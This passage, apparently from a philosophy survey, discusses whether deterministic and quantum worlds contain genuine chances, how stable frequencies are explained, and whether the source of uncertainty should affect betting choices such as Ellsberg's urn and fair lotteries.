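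But the coin is unusual. It is one centimetre wide and leaves the hand at ten metres per second, so it would rise about five metres and turn some 1,300 times before coming down. Keller's coin turned 20 times a second, and at that rate the same timing errors change the number of turns by only 0.014. If nothing else varied, the chance of heads would be above 99% or below 1% on roughly seven tosses in eight.

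Nerves also control how hard the thumb flicks, which Albrecht and Phillips leave out, and a change of a few per cent in the spin is enough to switch the result. If quantum events in the nerves and muscles cause that much variation, an ordinary toss has a genuine chance near one half. Albrecht and Phillips admit that they have probably neglected significant factors, and call their calculation a plausibility argument. In Physics World's *The quantum coin toss*, the philosopher David Papineau said that they were probably right, but that this wasn't very surprising, since a Geiger counter already shows how a chance event in an atom can have a large effect.

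Adlam (2022), in *Determinism Beyond Time Evolution*, takes the opposite view. She says that decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings suppresses quantum interference, usually keeps large-scale events from depending sensitively on quantum outcomes. On her view, our uncertainty about coins and dice comes entirely from not knowing how they start. But decoherence doesn't prevent small differences from growing. *Decoherence, chaos, quantum-classical correspondence, and the algorithmic arrow of time* argues that even the solar system is in principle indeterministic. Predicting a chaotic system further ahead requires knowing its starting positions and momenta ever more precisely, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precise both can be.

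Whether quantum indeterminism affects a particular gamble depends on how large the quantum differences are and how long they have to grow. *Determinism and Indeterminism* gives the example of friction between sliding surfaces, where quantum fluctuations might change the visible motion only if they are strong enough to break molecular bonds and chaos amplifies them quickly enough. *Classical vs quantum dynamics and the onset of chaos* (2026) shows by calculation that chaos in a model magnet amplifies quantum fluctuations until the magnet's behaviour differs from classical predictions.

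A coin's chance of landing heads could therefore be near one half a minute before the toss and near 1 or 0 once the coin is in the air. Similarly, if quantum events in a roulette croupier's body spread the wheel's starting speed over a few degrees per second, that range covers many black and red bands, so black has a genuine chance of about one half before the spin. Casinos often keep taking bets once the wheel is turning, when its starting speed is already settled. An incompatibilist can treat a late bet like a bet on the coin under the cup, and say that the earlier chance makes one half the reasonable credence.

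Albrecht and Phillips invite counterexamples, since a single useful probability with no quantum source would refute their general claim. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested betting on the millionth digit of pi. They reply that someone who knew the digits could choose only those that are 1, so the bet is fair only if whoever chooses the digit does so without regard to its value. They expect quantum events in that person's brain, or in whatever device makes the choice, to ensure this. That may explain why bettors break even over a long series of such bets. But once someone has chosen the millionth digit, no chance remains, and a person who hasn't computed it should still be 50% confident that it is even.

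Briggs rejects the argument that deterministic chance is unnecessary because quantum indeterminism makes larger events indeterministic too. Even if Albrecht and Phillips are right about every actual casino, they have explained only where the chances in our world come from. People in a deterministic world could have the same roulette wheels and the same long-run results, and philosophers would still disagree about whether those people were right to talk about chances.

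### Three accounts of quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics describes a system with a wave function, which assigns an amplitude to each possible result of a measurement. According to the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. If a particle has an amplitude of 0.6 for "spin up" and 0.8 for "spin down", the probabilities are 36% and 64%.

The wave function changes according to the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic. If we apply this equation to the particle, the measuring device and the physicist together, we get a superposition, a combination of a state in which the physicist sees "up" and one in which the physicist sees "down". The equation never yields just one of these results, yet physicists always see just one. This is the measurement problem. Some theories that solve it are deterministic and others are not.

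Collapse theories modify the Schrödinger equation so that the wave function occasionally jumps at random to a state in which some particle has a fairly definite position. In the version that Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed in 1986, this happens to any one particle only once in several hundred million years on average. A measuring device contains so many particles that some of them undergo a jump almost at once, which gives the whole device a definite reading. The laws specify the chances of the jumps, and nothing in the past determines when or where they occur. If a theory of this kind is true, there are genuine chances even by incompatibilists' standards.

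Bohm's theory keeps the Schrödinger equation and adds particles that always have definite positions. The wave function guides the particles deterministically, so a particle's starting position determines whether the device reads "up" or "down". The theory's probabilities come from an assumption that the starting positions follow the Born rule. Chen (2023), in *Laws of Physics*, cites a suggestion by the philosopher Jeffrey Barrett that this assumption is as important to the theory's success as its equations of motion. But the outcome is still determined, so if Bohm's theory is true, an incompatibilist has to say that even a radioactive atom's chance of decaying within the hour is 1 or 0.

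Hugh Everett's theory, also known as the many-worlds interpretation, contains only the wave function and the Schrödinger equation. After the measurement, a physicist sees "up" in some branches and "down" in others, and decoherence keeps the branches from noticeably affecting each other. The theory is deterministic, but it doesn't fit the usual argument from determinism to chances of 0 and 1. In that argument, Schaffer's ideal expert, who knows the whole past and all the laws, should be able to say how the bet will turn out. In Everett's theory, the expert knows that the bettor will win in some branches and lose in others.

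If both results are certain to occur, it is unclear what a probability of 64% could describe. *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* discusses the physicist Lev Vaidman's proposal that it describes ignorance. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping pill before the measurement and wakes up afterwards without having seen the result. Each of the experimenter's successors is in a branch with a definite result but doesn't know which one. This explains the uncertainty, but not why the probability should be 64%.

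### Betting on every branch

Branches divide constantly, for reasons unrelated to the bet, and there is no precise number of them. This makes it hard to derive probabilities by counting branches and treating each as equally probable. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) reports that critics discredited branch counting long ago, and that the philosopher Simon Saunders has since revived it in a form that counts only branches of equal amplitude.

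The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1999 that the number comes from the theory of rational choice. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, developed the argument into a proof. It concerns someone who believes Everett's theory, knows the squared amplitude of each result, which Wallace calls its weight, and cares about what happens to all of their future selves. The conclusion is that this person must bet as if each weight were a probability. In outline, the reasoning goes like this:

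1. Suppose "up" and "down" each have a weight of 1/2. One bet pays £10 on "up" and another pays £10 on "down". Either way, the bettor's successors have £10 in branches with half the weight and nothing in the rest. The bettor cares about the money and not about the word on the screen, so should value the two bets equally. This amounts to treating "up" and "down" as equally probable.
2. Now suppose "up" has a weight of 2/3 and "down" has 1/3. In the "up" branches, someone makes a further measurement with two equally weighted results that have no effect on the payout. There are now three groups of branches, each with a weight of 1/3, and by the reasoning in step 1 the bettor should treat them as equally probable.
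3. Two of these groups contain "up". The further measurement made no difference to anything the bettor cares about, so the bettor should have treated "up" as having a probability of 2/3 from the start.

A similar division works for other fractions, and assuming continuity extends the result to irrational numbers. If a bet wins £10 on "up" and loses £10 on "down", its value in the second case is 2/3 × £10 − 1/3 × £10, or about £3.33. Someone who counted one branch for each result would value the bet at £0 before the further measurement and £3.33 afterwards, even though the measurement didn't change the payout.

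*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) reports that the proof is mostly correct and that its remaining problems seem fixable. Critics therefore concentrate on its assumptions, above all that a rational person must treat results of equal weight alike. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) argues that this assumption is equivalent to the Born rule, so the proof gains nothing unless there is some more direct reason to accept the assumption. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) similarly argues that Deutsch's original version relies on an unstated probabilistic assumption.

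Adlam and Barandes (2026) ask in *Against Many Worlds* why anyone should be rational in Wallace's sense. The usual reason for following a rule of rational choice is that it makes success more probable, but nobody can give that reason until the argument has established what "probable" means. Some of the bettor's successors will do badly by following the Born rule. Wallace can reply that their branches have a very small total weight, but it would be circular to add that the bettor is therefore unlikely to end up in one.

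Another worry is that the argument for branches may already rely on probability. To show that branches form, physicists ignore interference terms with very small amplitudes, and the natural justification is that these terms are improbable. *Incoherent?* (2025) grants that Everett's theory would be circular if this justification depended on Wallace's proof, which takes branches for granted. It replies that we can have good evidence for the emergence of branches without first interpreting anything as a probability.

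Wallace's best reply is that other theories of chance are no better off. Coherence alone doesn't tie anyone's credences to chances, and philosophers who want the connection usually assume the Principal Principle, whereas the Everettian at least has an argument for a similar rule. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the Principal Principle as a bare assumption. But Everettians must also explain why a bettor should care less about the losing branches, which they think are as real as the winning ones. Step 1 makes it reasonable to treat equal weights alike, and the rest follows quite naturally from that. It's less clear that someone who refused to treat them alike would be making a mistake.

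### What experiments can decide

Experiments confirm that results occur with the frequencies the Born rule predicts. They can't show whether Bohm or Everett is right, because the two theories agree on the probability of every measurement result. Chen (2022) adds in *Strong Determinism* that this will remain true however good our instruments become. He assumes here that Everettians can solve their problem with probability, though he doubts they can. If they can't, it is unclear whether observed frequencies are evidence for their theory.

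Collapse theories are different because their random jumps would slightly disturb matter. Physicists can look for the faint heating or radiation the jumps would cause, or for a loss of interference in objects large enough that collapse should destroy it. Clearly detecting any of these effects would be strong evidence for genuine chances. Finding none rules out particular versions, but others have rarer or weaker jumps and make predictions very close to Everett's. The jumps can only be so rare or weak, however, because they have to give measuring devices definite readings.

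So incompatibilists who rely on quantum mechanics to justify what people say in casinos are taking a risk, because they need collapse, or something like it, to occur and to affect the croupier enough. They can still be 50% confident of black while they wait to find out, but not nearly so confident that black has a chance of one half.

### Laws about the whole of history

Determinism, as Laplace understood it, concerns how one state of the world leads to the next. Adlam thinks some laws may instead apply to the whole of history at once. A law that seems to give each event of a certain type a chance of one half might require that half of all such events, past and future, have a particular outcome. The past would not determine the next outcome, and events would look random to people, but a description of history as a whole would not need probability.

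Hoefer treats chances as summaries of frequencies, whereas Adlam proposes that the law is more fundamental and constrains the frequencies. Such a law could exist even if an event of the relevant type happened only once or never. She compares observing these events to drawing balls from a jar without putting them back. Suppose the law requires half of all outcomes to be A, and the first 100 are all B. If there are only 1,000 events in history, 500 of the remaining 900 must be A, so the next one should be A with a probability of about 56%, and a gambler who thinks that A is "due" would be right.

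With 10¹¹ events, the same run of 100 would raise the probability only to 0.5000000005, which nobody could detect. With infinitely many events it would have no effect. Adlam accepts this consequence and argues that our intuitions about independence come mostly from coins and dice, whose probabilities she thinks depend on ignorance anyway. Her proposal would suit incompatibilists better than it might seem, because the complete past and the laws do not entail the next outcome. A reasonable credence given both can therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1, as Lewis's reformulated principle requires of a genuine chance.

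Chen describes a much stricter form of determinism, called strong determinism, in which a theory's laws allow exactly one possible world. Newton's laws would meet this standard only if the universe's exact starting state were added as a further law, and that law would be hopelessly complicated. Chen proposes a simple theory that also allows only one world.

He starts from Everett's theory and the Past Hypothesis. A quantum version of Albert and Loewer's package would spread probability uniformly over all the initial wave functions that the Past Hypothesis allows. Physicists can represent a spread of this kind with a single mathematical object called a density matrix:

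W₀ = P ÷ d,

where P picks out the allowed states and d is the number of dimensions of the space they form. Normally a density matrix of this kind would express our ignorance of the true state. Chen proposes that W₀ *is* the true state, and that it is a law of nature that the universe began in it. A deterministic equation fixes everything that follows.

In this theory the universe could not have begun in any other way, so there is no initial distribution left for Loewer to count as a law or for Demarest to count as a real chance. It also becomes difficult to say what would have happened if the bookmaker had tossed the coin harder, since the laws allow no world in which history as a whole is different. Chen suggests looking for the alternatives in other branches, where a bookmaker does toss it harder. (A Bohmian version would leave the particles' starting positions open, so it would allow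 many worlds in the philosopher's sense.)

The bettor's position hardly changes. Someone with unlimited powers of calculation could work out from the laws alone that a certain quantum bet wins in branches with half the weight and loses in the rest, but they would still need to learn which branch they were in to know whether they had won the £10.

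## Whether stable frequencies need objective probabilities to explain them

Someone who rolls a fair die 6,000 times will usually see each face about 1,000 times. So will someone with a different fair die in another country, and neither result depends on whether anyone was wondering how the dice would land. These stable frequencies are the basis of the main argument against treating all probability as ignorance. A credence of one sixth can help a gambler choose a bet, but it does not affect how a die lands. If the probability of one sixth explains why each face comes up about a sixth of the time, it seems to belong to the dice and the way people roll them.

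The replies are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose someone in a deterministic world tosses a coin 1,000 times and gets 503 heads. If the tosses are independent and each has a probability of one half of landing heads, the probability of a total between 470 and 530 is about 95%. But the past and the laws of nature already fixed all 1,000 results, so it is not obvious what the 95% adds to an explanation of the total.

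### Emery's argument from explanation

Probabilities in deterministic theories tell us what to expect, but Emery thinks this is a weak reason to call them objective, because reasonable credences could do the same job. A better argument starts from what the probabilities explain. Newton's laws allow a gas to gather in one half of its box, and physicists explain why we never see this by saying that it is extremely improbable. Nothing about our evidence or our way of reasoning can help to explain what a gas does, so the probability in this explanation must be objective. People also cite low probability to explain why nobody sees a fair coin land heads 100 times in a row.

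On Emery's approach, we should accept whatever probabilities explain stable long-run frequencies, and count them as chances even if the laws are deterministic. She grants that other explanations may be available, but thinks scientists use probabilistic ones so routinely that we should accept them by default. She also proposes that deterministic chances are objective measures over a class of alternative possibilities, such as the different ways someone might have tossed a coin.

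Emery's argument is a problem for some other compatibilists. On best-system accounts, the chance of heads is one half partly because coins land heads about half the time. She objects that this chance therefore cannot explain that frequency. For much the same reason, the average height of a class cannot explain why its pupils are tall.

A defender of best systems can reply that 1,000 tosses are a tiny part of history. If nobody had made them, the chance would still have been one half because of all the other tosses, so this series does not explain itself. But a toss in Lisbon does not cause a coin in Osaka to land heads, and the reply does not explain the frequency of heads among all the tosses there will ever be. Loewer has answered a similar objection about laws by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. Events explain laws by constituting them, while laws explain events by showing how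 they fit a wider pattern. If fitting a pattern is enough, the 503 heads have an explanation, but the pattern itself is brute, meaning that nothing explains why coins follow it.

### Ismael's argument from prediction and evidence

Ismael, in *Probability in Deterministic Physics*, defends objective probabilities without relying on what they explain. Nobody knows the exact state of the universe, and what people do know is compatible with many exact states, and so with many possible histories. Deterministic laws do not settle how much confidence to place in each history. A physicist doing an experiment ignores the possibility that a comet will destroy the apparatus, or that all the air in the room will collect in one corner, although the laws allow both. To justify this, the physicist needs a measure over the possible histories, which assigns a size to each group of them and makes the groups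 in which such things happen very small.

Judging evidence also requires a measure. Newton's laws allow a balanced coin tossed 1,000 times to land heads any number of times from 0 to 1,000, depending on how it is tossed. If compatibility with the laws were all that mattered, 1,000 heads would be no evidence that the coin was unbalanced. We think it is strong evidence because a balanced coin would need very special starting conditions to produce that result, where "special" means having a small measure. Ismael concludes that a theory without a measure makes practically no predictions, and that practically no evidence could support it. Loewer thinks that adding probabilities to deterministic laws makes them fit the world better. Ismael makes the stronger claim that without a measure there is no objective notion of fit beyond logical compatibility.

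Laplace's vast intelligence could calculate the result of any toss from the laws and the exact state, so it would never need a measure to predict one. But it could not work out from them the probability that an ordinary toss lands heads, because the same laws give different answers when combined with different measures.

Ismael allows that a Bayesian can accept all this and regard the measure as a recommended set of credences. But she thinks the choice of measure must fit the facts. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If all lengths are equally probable, the probability that a cube's side is under 1 cm is 1/2. If all face areas up to 4 cm² are equally probable, it is 1/4. Which answer is right depends on the cubes the factory actually makes. Ismael argues that even a claim to know nothing relies on such facts. A dinner guest who gives equal credence to every recipe in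 the host's cookbook has no idea what is for dinner, but one who gives a credence of one half to sea bass on quinoa pilaf, and one half to everything else combined, seems to have inside information.

The cube example gives us good reason to correct our measure in light of experience, but weaker reason to think the measure is more than a well-informed credence, since de Finetti's bettor would also change their mind after seeing a few hundred cubes. Knowing how the sizes are distributed also does not explain why the factory produces them in those proportions. Ismael may therefore be right that every usable deterministic theory includes a measure, but that would still leave Emery's question about the 503 heads unanswered.

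### Citing the starting conditions

The most direct reply to Emery is that stable frequencies in a deterministic world already have a complete explanation. She attributes this reply to Schaffer and the philosopher Roman Frigg, who point to the exact initial state of a gas and the laws that govern it. For the coin, we would list the upward speed and spin of each of the 1,000 tosses and calculate that 503 of them lead to heads. We would then not need a probability to explain the result of any toss.

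A list of each toss's starting conditions explains very well why there were 503 heads and not 502. It explains less well why the total was close to 500, since a similar list would have explained 700 heads equally well. Each further series would need its own list, and none of the lists would include what the series have in common. The lists therefore leave unexplained why starting conditions keep dividing about equally between those that lead to heads and those that lead to tails. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because thousands of strangers get similar totals, and almost any way of tossing a coin vigorously would have produced them.

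### Typical starting conditions

Defenders of typicality build an explanation out of that last fact. A result is typical if the overwhelming majority of possible starting conditions lead to it. Bricmont illustrates the idea with a model from the mathematician Mark Kac. Place a very large number of particles at equal distances around a circle, give each a plus sign, and mark one in ten of the gaps between them. At each step, every particle moves clockwise to the next place, and it changes sign if it crosses a marked gap. The process is deterministic and works equally well in reverse. For nearly every way of placing the marks, the proportion of pluses minus the proportion of minuses after t steps is close to

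(1 − 2/10)ᵗ = 0.8ᵗ.

About 55% of the particles are plus after ten steps, and about 50.6% after twenty. A few arrangements of the marks give different results. For example, if the marks fall on exactly every tenth gap, each particle crosses one mark in its first ten steps, so all of them are then minus. But such arrangements are a tiny fraction of the total, so we can explain the nearly even split by saying that almost every arrangement leads to one, without listing where the marks are.

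In Kac's model, we can measure a majority by counting arrangements. Counting doesn't work for coin tosses, because infinitely many starting conditions would give about 500 heads in 1,000 tosses and infinitely many would give 1,000. "Most" therefore has no meaning until we choose a measure. The standard measure is volume, as in Albert and Loewer's package, but Chen points out that typicality can use any measure that agrees with volume about which results are typical. On one measure, all but two in ten billion of the starting conditions might give between 400 and 600 heads, and on another, all but five in ten billion, but that difference doesn't matter to a defender of typicality. Defenders also don't need to give a single toss a probability of one half, because they can say that a total near 500 heads is typical of 1,000 tosses without saying that either heads or tails is typical of one.

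Some measures give results that differ much more than this. A comb-shaped measure that gives nine times as much weight to the starting conditions for heads would make about 900 heads typical and about 500 extremely rare. Bricmont admits that the explanation fails unless ordinary volume is in some sense the natural measure. He defends it as the most symmetrical one, since shifting or rotating a region does not change its volume. Others defend it by pointing out that Newton's laws preserve volumes as states develop. Bricmont does not think this is the best argument, because in some systems that do not preserve volume, nearly all starting points, measured by volume, still lead to the same long-run statistics.

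Ismael's cubes suggest that only experience can settle which measure to use. But if we choose a measure because it makes the observed frequencies typical, we can hardly explain those frequencies by saying that they are typical. Emery finds a similar circularity in best-system accounts. One way to avoid it is to choose the measure using evidence from other phenomena, such as gases, and then apply it to coins.

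It is also unclear why a large measure should explain anything. The coin's actual starting conditions could have been exceptional, however small the measure of such conditions. If a large measure gives us reason to expect a typical result, it seems to be just a probability. If it doesn't, the fact that most starting conditions lead to about 500 heads does little to explain why the actual ones did.

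### Bricmont's Bayesian explanation

Bricmont accepts that the measure tells us what to expect, and treats it as a reasonable credence. When about half of a long series of tosses land heads, Bricmont says, we do not feel that anything special needs explaining. If 900 out of 1,000 landed heads, we would look for a cause, such as a weight inside the coin. This suggests that, in general, when we could not have predicted something for certain, our partial knowledge explains it if we would have predicted it using reasonable probabilities. If all we know is that the coin looks symmetrical, every sequence of 1,000 results is equally probable, and about 95% of them contain between 470 and 530 heads, so a total of 503 is unsurprising.

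But people can expect something without understanding it. People who live by the sea expect the tide to come in even if they have no idea what causes it. And ignorance does not always lead to the right prediction. A bettor who regards every total from 0 to 1,000 as equally probable, as someone might with a bent coin, gives a total between 470 and 530 a probability of only 61/1,001, or about 6%. Bricmont's bettor does better by relying on the coin's symmetry, which is a fact about the coin.

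The tosses follow deterministic laws, and most starting conditions lead to about 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, whatever anyone knows. Bricmont would therefore not accept that ignorance makes the coin land heads half the time. Bricmont thinks human judgment enters in deciding what counts as a satisfactory explanation, as it does even when the explanation involves no probability. The actual starting conditions remain a brute fact, and Bricmont thinks we can decline to explain why they were not exceptional.

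### Dynamics and reasonable credences

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, Gallow agrees with Loewer that ignorance cannot explain how a physical system behaves. On Gallow's account, a chance combines the system's dynamics with a reasonable credence about its starting conditions. Only the dynamics explain the result, and the credence shows that it was to be expected. Similarly, when an explanation cites laws that logically entail a result, the entailment makes the explanation a good one but is not one of the causes.

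Gallow compares the coin to a marble dropped into a bowl. The marble comes to rest at the bottom from every starting position because the bottom is the point of lowest potential energy, so we can explain where it ends up without knowing where it started. The dynamics of the coin work similarly, except that most starting conditions, rather than all of them, lead to about 500 heads.

Suppose someone tosses a second coin 1,000 times and it never lands heads, which has a probability of about one in 10³⁰¹. Philosophers whom Michael Strevens calls elitists think that only high probabilities explain results, so they accept an explanation of the first coin's results but not of the second's. Egalitarians accept both. Gallow can accommodate either view. Egalitarians need only the dynamics, which were equally relevant to both coins. Elitists also need the credences to show that the first result was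 to be expected and the second was not.

The weakness of this account is that the dynamics are also compatible with 900 heads. A tosser with superhuman control could produce that total without changing the equation for the coin. Gallow replies that any account of chance should allow for improbable results. This is fair, but it does not explain why there were 503 heads and not 900. That explanation also requires the fact that the tosser's actual speeds and spins were spread fairly evenly over neighbouring bands. This fact involves neither credences nor chances, although Strevens uses frequencies of this kind to define chances.

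With that fact included, the method of arbitrary functions explains the total. It assumes less than it explains, because its premises don't include the value one half. The smoothness of the spread still needs a cause, and tracing it back would eventually lead to the initial conditions of the universe.

### Lyon's third kind of probability

Lyon (2011), in *Deterministic probability*, rejects the assumption that every probability is either a chance or a credence. At noon, statistical mechanics gives probabilities to the microstates that an ice cube might have at that moment, although the cube is already in exactly one of them. By Lewis's argument about the fixed past, the actual microstate therefore has a chance of 1 at noon. This argument uses no premise about the laws, so it applies even if the world is indeterministic. Lyon concludes that the probabilities of statistical mechanics are not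 chances. Hoefer would reply that information about the microstate is inadmissible, and Lyon concedes that the two sides may simply have different intuitions about chance here.

Lyon also denies that these probabilities are credences, because they are objective. He calls them counterfactual probabilities because their distinctive role in an explanation is to show what would have happened if things had been different. For the coin, the 95% would mean that if the tosser had begun these tosses somewhat differently, the total would very probably still have been close to 500. The list of 1,000 actual speeds and spins doesn't include this information, which is a large part of what people want to know when they ask why the total was near 500.

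We still need a way to weigh the alternatives. Lyon sketches an analysis, based on work by the philosopher John Bigelow, that uses the similarities between possibilities. Deciding which similarities matter is difficult in much the same way as choosing a measure of typicality. A defender of typicality could also convey the same information about alternative tosses without adding a third kind of probability. Lyon's proposal also leaves the actual starting conditions unexplained.

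### Whether genuine chances would explain more

Suppose instead that the coin is indeterministic and has a genuine chance of one half of landing heads on every toss. It could still land heads 900 times. As Ismael (2011) notes in *A Modest Proposal About Chance*, the link between chances and frequencies is only probabilistic, and the two can differ however long the series is. So believers in genuine chance also accept without explanation that the coin did not do something very improbable.

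Woodward (2026), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, draws the more radical conclusion that probabilities don't explain the total number of heads in a series of tosses. He holds that an explanation identifies what a result depends on. The coin's composition and the way people toss it can explain why its probability of heads is one half. But this probability implies only other probabilities, such as a 95% chance of a total between 470 and 530. If that 95% chance were enough to explain the total, a 95% chance of winning a single bet would also be enough to explain why someone won it, which Woodward denies.

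This challenges Emery's premise that probabilities explain frequencies and gives us another reason to believe in the probabilities. If a coin has a 70% probability of landing heads, the probability of exactly 700 heads in 1,000 tosses is only 2.75%, yet that result would be excellent evidence that the coin's probability of heads is 70%. Statisticians can test such hypotheses without deciding whether the probability explains the result. Woodward can therefore accept that a coin's probability is objectively correct while rejecting Emery's argument for it.

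Physicists can explain why a gas fills its box by describing how its molecules move from almost any starting arrangement. Someone who thinks that a deterministic world contains no chances can give the same explanation.

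## Whether the source of uncertainty should change a choice

Someone deciding whether to bet on a coin may want to know whether it has already landed, or whether the past has already fixed how it will land. If their credence in heads is one half in every case, it is not obvious why this should matter to them. It might matter because of what they can find out, because they dislike unknown probabilities, or because the choice raises questions of fairness or risks harming other people.

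### The argument for indifference

Expected utility depends only on a bettor's credences and on how much they value the results. If their credence in winning is one half, a ticket that pays £10 is worth £5 to them, whether it depends on the covered coin, the deterministic toss, the atom or the digit of pi. Savage's axioms lead to the same conclusion, at least for the coins and the atom.

In an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, you hold a ticket in a lottery that a quantum device will decide tonight. Someone offers to swap it for a scratch card with the same odds and prize, and to add a little cash. The card is already a winner or a loser, but Frick sees no good reason to refuse. Anyone who refuses gives up money and has to explain what they get in return.

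They might say that the quantum ticket has a real chance of winning, while the card may have none. Chances surely matter to choice, and Richard Bradley's *Chance as a Guide to Life* (2025) defends the principle that if two actions can lead only to the same good result or the same bad one, you should choose the one with the higher chance of the good result. But this principle applies only to people who know the chances. On Lewis's view, the card's chance of winning is now either 1, which is better than the ticket's, or 0, which is worse, and you are equally confident of each. If you became 51% confident that the card was a winner, you should prefer it to the ticket, even though you would still be 49% confident that it had no chance.

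### A free look under the cup

Suppose a bookmaker offers an even-money bet of $100 on either side of a coin that is already under a cup. The bettor's expected gain is $0.

Now suppose the bookmaker lets the bettor lift the cup first. If the coin shows heads, the bettor bets on heads and wins $100. If it shows tails, they bet on tails and win $100. The expected gain is now

0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100,

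so a bettor who cares only about money should be willing to pay anything up to $100 for the look. A poor look is worth less. If the bettor gets only a glimpse, and identifies the right side 80% of the time, the expected gain is 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $100 = $60.

If an atom's decay is undetermined, nothing that exists now could reveal the result. The result of a deterministic coin toss is already fixed, but finding it out would take a high-speed camera and a fast computer.

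This is a real practical difference, but it concerns what the bettor can do, and the rule for choosing stays the same.

| Act | Coin under the cup | Undetermined atom |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on one side now | $0 | $0 |
| Look first, then bet | $100 | Not available |

If the bookmaker glues the cup to the table, the bettor can't look at the coin, so the coin loses its advantage. If the bookmaker still takes bets on the atom after the time is up, waiting is worth as much as lifting the cup, because the bettor only needs to get the information before betting closes.

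Savage held that free information never makes a person worse off, as long as it leaves their options unchanged and they make no mistakes in using it. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) describes a case where this claim needs some care. Someone would enjoy watching the boat race between Oxford and Cambridge only if they don't know who will win, because not knowing is part of what they enjoy. A gambler who bets small sums for the suspense could decline to learn the result in advance for the same reason.

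Someone else may already have seen the result. Suppose the bookmaker offers a bet on heads only, and the bettor thinks there is a 20% probability that the bookmaker has peeked and seen tails. Their credence in heads should be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which gives the $100 bet an expected value of −$20. They should refuse it, though they could accept the same bet on an atom. The problem would not arise if the bettor could choose the side. The suspicion affects the choice by changing the bettor's credence, so the ordinary expected utility calculation already accounts for it.

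### Unknown proportions

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and people can bet on its colour.

| Bet on | Red drawn | Black drawn | Yellow drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

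Ellsberg expected many people to prefer "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Both times they would be choosing the bet with a known probability of winning, which is one third for "red" and two thirds for "black or yellow". No set of credences fits both preferences. The first requires more confidence in red than in black, and the second requires the reverse, since yellow adds the same probability to both bets. The preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, because the bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

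Ellsberg called the lack of a known probability "ambiguity." A person can dislike ambiguity without preferring genuine chance to mere ignorance, or the reverse, though the two attitudes are easy to confuse.

| | Result already settled | Result undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Known probability | A fair coin under a cup | An atom with a known half-life |
| Unknown probability | A bent coin under a cup | An atom whose half-life nobody has measured |

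Someone who dislikes ambiguity will prefer a fair coin to a bent coin of unknown bias, and an atom with a known half-life to one whose half-life is unknown. But disliking ambiguity gives them no reason to prefer an atom with a known half-life to a fair coin that has already been tossed and is hidden under a cup.

Bradley (2015), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, defends ambiguity aversion as rational, using a smaller urn with one red ball and two others, each black or yellow. A bet on red has a chance of 1/3 whatever the other balls are. A bet on black has a chance of 2/3, 1/3 or 0, depending on whether there are two black balls, one or none. If the bettor thinks these three cases are equally probable, their credence in winning is 1/3 for either bet.

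But people can value chances the way they often value money, so that each further increase is worth less than the one before. Suppose that chances of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 of winning the $100 are worth 0, 50, 80 and 100 to the bettor. The bet on red is worth 50, and the bet on black is worth (80 + 50 + 0)/3, or about 43. The bet on "black or yellow" is worth 80, and the bet on "red or yellow" is worth (50 + 80 + 100)/3, or about 77. The bettor therefore has Ellsberg's preferences while maximising expected utility. Bradley gives up only the standard assumption, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, that a one-half chance of a prize is worth exactly half as much as the prize.

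On Bradley's view, this need not undermine the argument for indifference. Suppose a chance of one half is worth 67 to this bettor, which fits the other values. A ticket on an atom is then worth 67, but a ticket on the coin under the cup is worth only (100 + 0)/2 = 50 if the coin now has a chance of 1 or 0 of showing heads. Bradley thinks it is a mistake to be averse in this way when a process with known chances has decided which chance one gets. If the toss had a chance of one half, it was such a process, so the covered coin should also be worth 67.

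An incompatibilist denies that the deterministic toss ever had a chance of one half, and could therefore value it at 50 and pay extra for the atom. This is consistent, but strange if all one wants is the money. Bradley's example of someone who values chances for their own sake is a mountain climber who would find climbing pointless without some danger. A gambler may feel the same about suspense, but a deterministic coin provides suspense too.

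The best-known objection to ambiguity aversion is that it leads people to change their minds in predictable ways. Suppose someone holds the bet on "red or yellow" and pays $1 to swap it for "black or yellow". After the draw, a referee says whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win and the dollar was wasted. If it is not, the person is choosing between red and black. They still prefer red, so they pay another dollar to swap back. Either way, they would have done better to keep the original bet. They can avoid the loss by refusing to swap back, but then their choice between red and black depends on what they would have won if the ball had been yellow. Bradley and Stefánsson note in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that the same kind of objection applies to people who care about fairness.

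The statistician Howard Raiffa pointed out soon after Ellsberg's paper that people can often remove ambiguity for themselves. If the bettor may choose between black and yellow, they can toss a fair coin to decide. Their chance of winning is then 1/2 × 60/90 = 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow balls, the same as for red. Similarly, someone who may call either side of a covered coin, even a bent one, can toss a second, fair coin to decide what to call. So a dislike of ambiguity may be reasonable when the bookmaker fixes the colour or the side, but a bettor who is free to choose has very little reason for it.

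### Lotteries already drawn

People who lose a lottery for a kidney may care about how the hospital ran it as well as the result. In *Selecting people randomly*, John Broome (1984) asks when fairness requires choosing at random among people who need something scarce. On his account, each person with a claim to the kidney is owed some satisfaction of that claim, and if only one can have the kidney, an equal chance of getting it is the next best thing. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, draws on Broome's remark that losers have a greater complaint if they could never have won.

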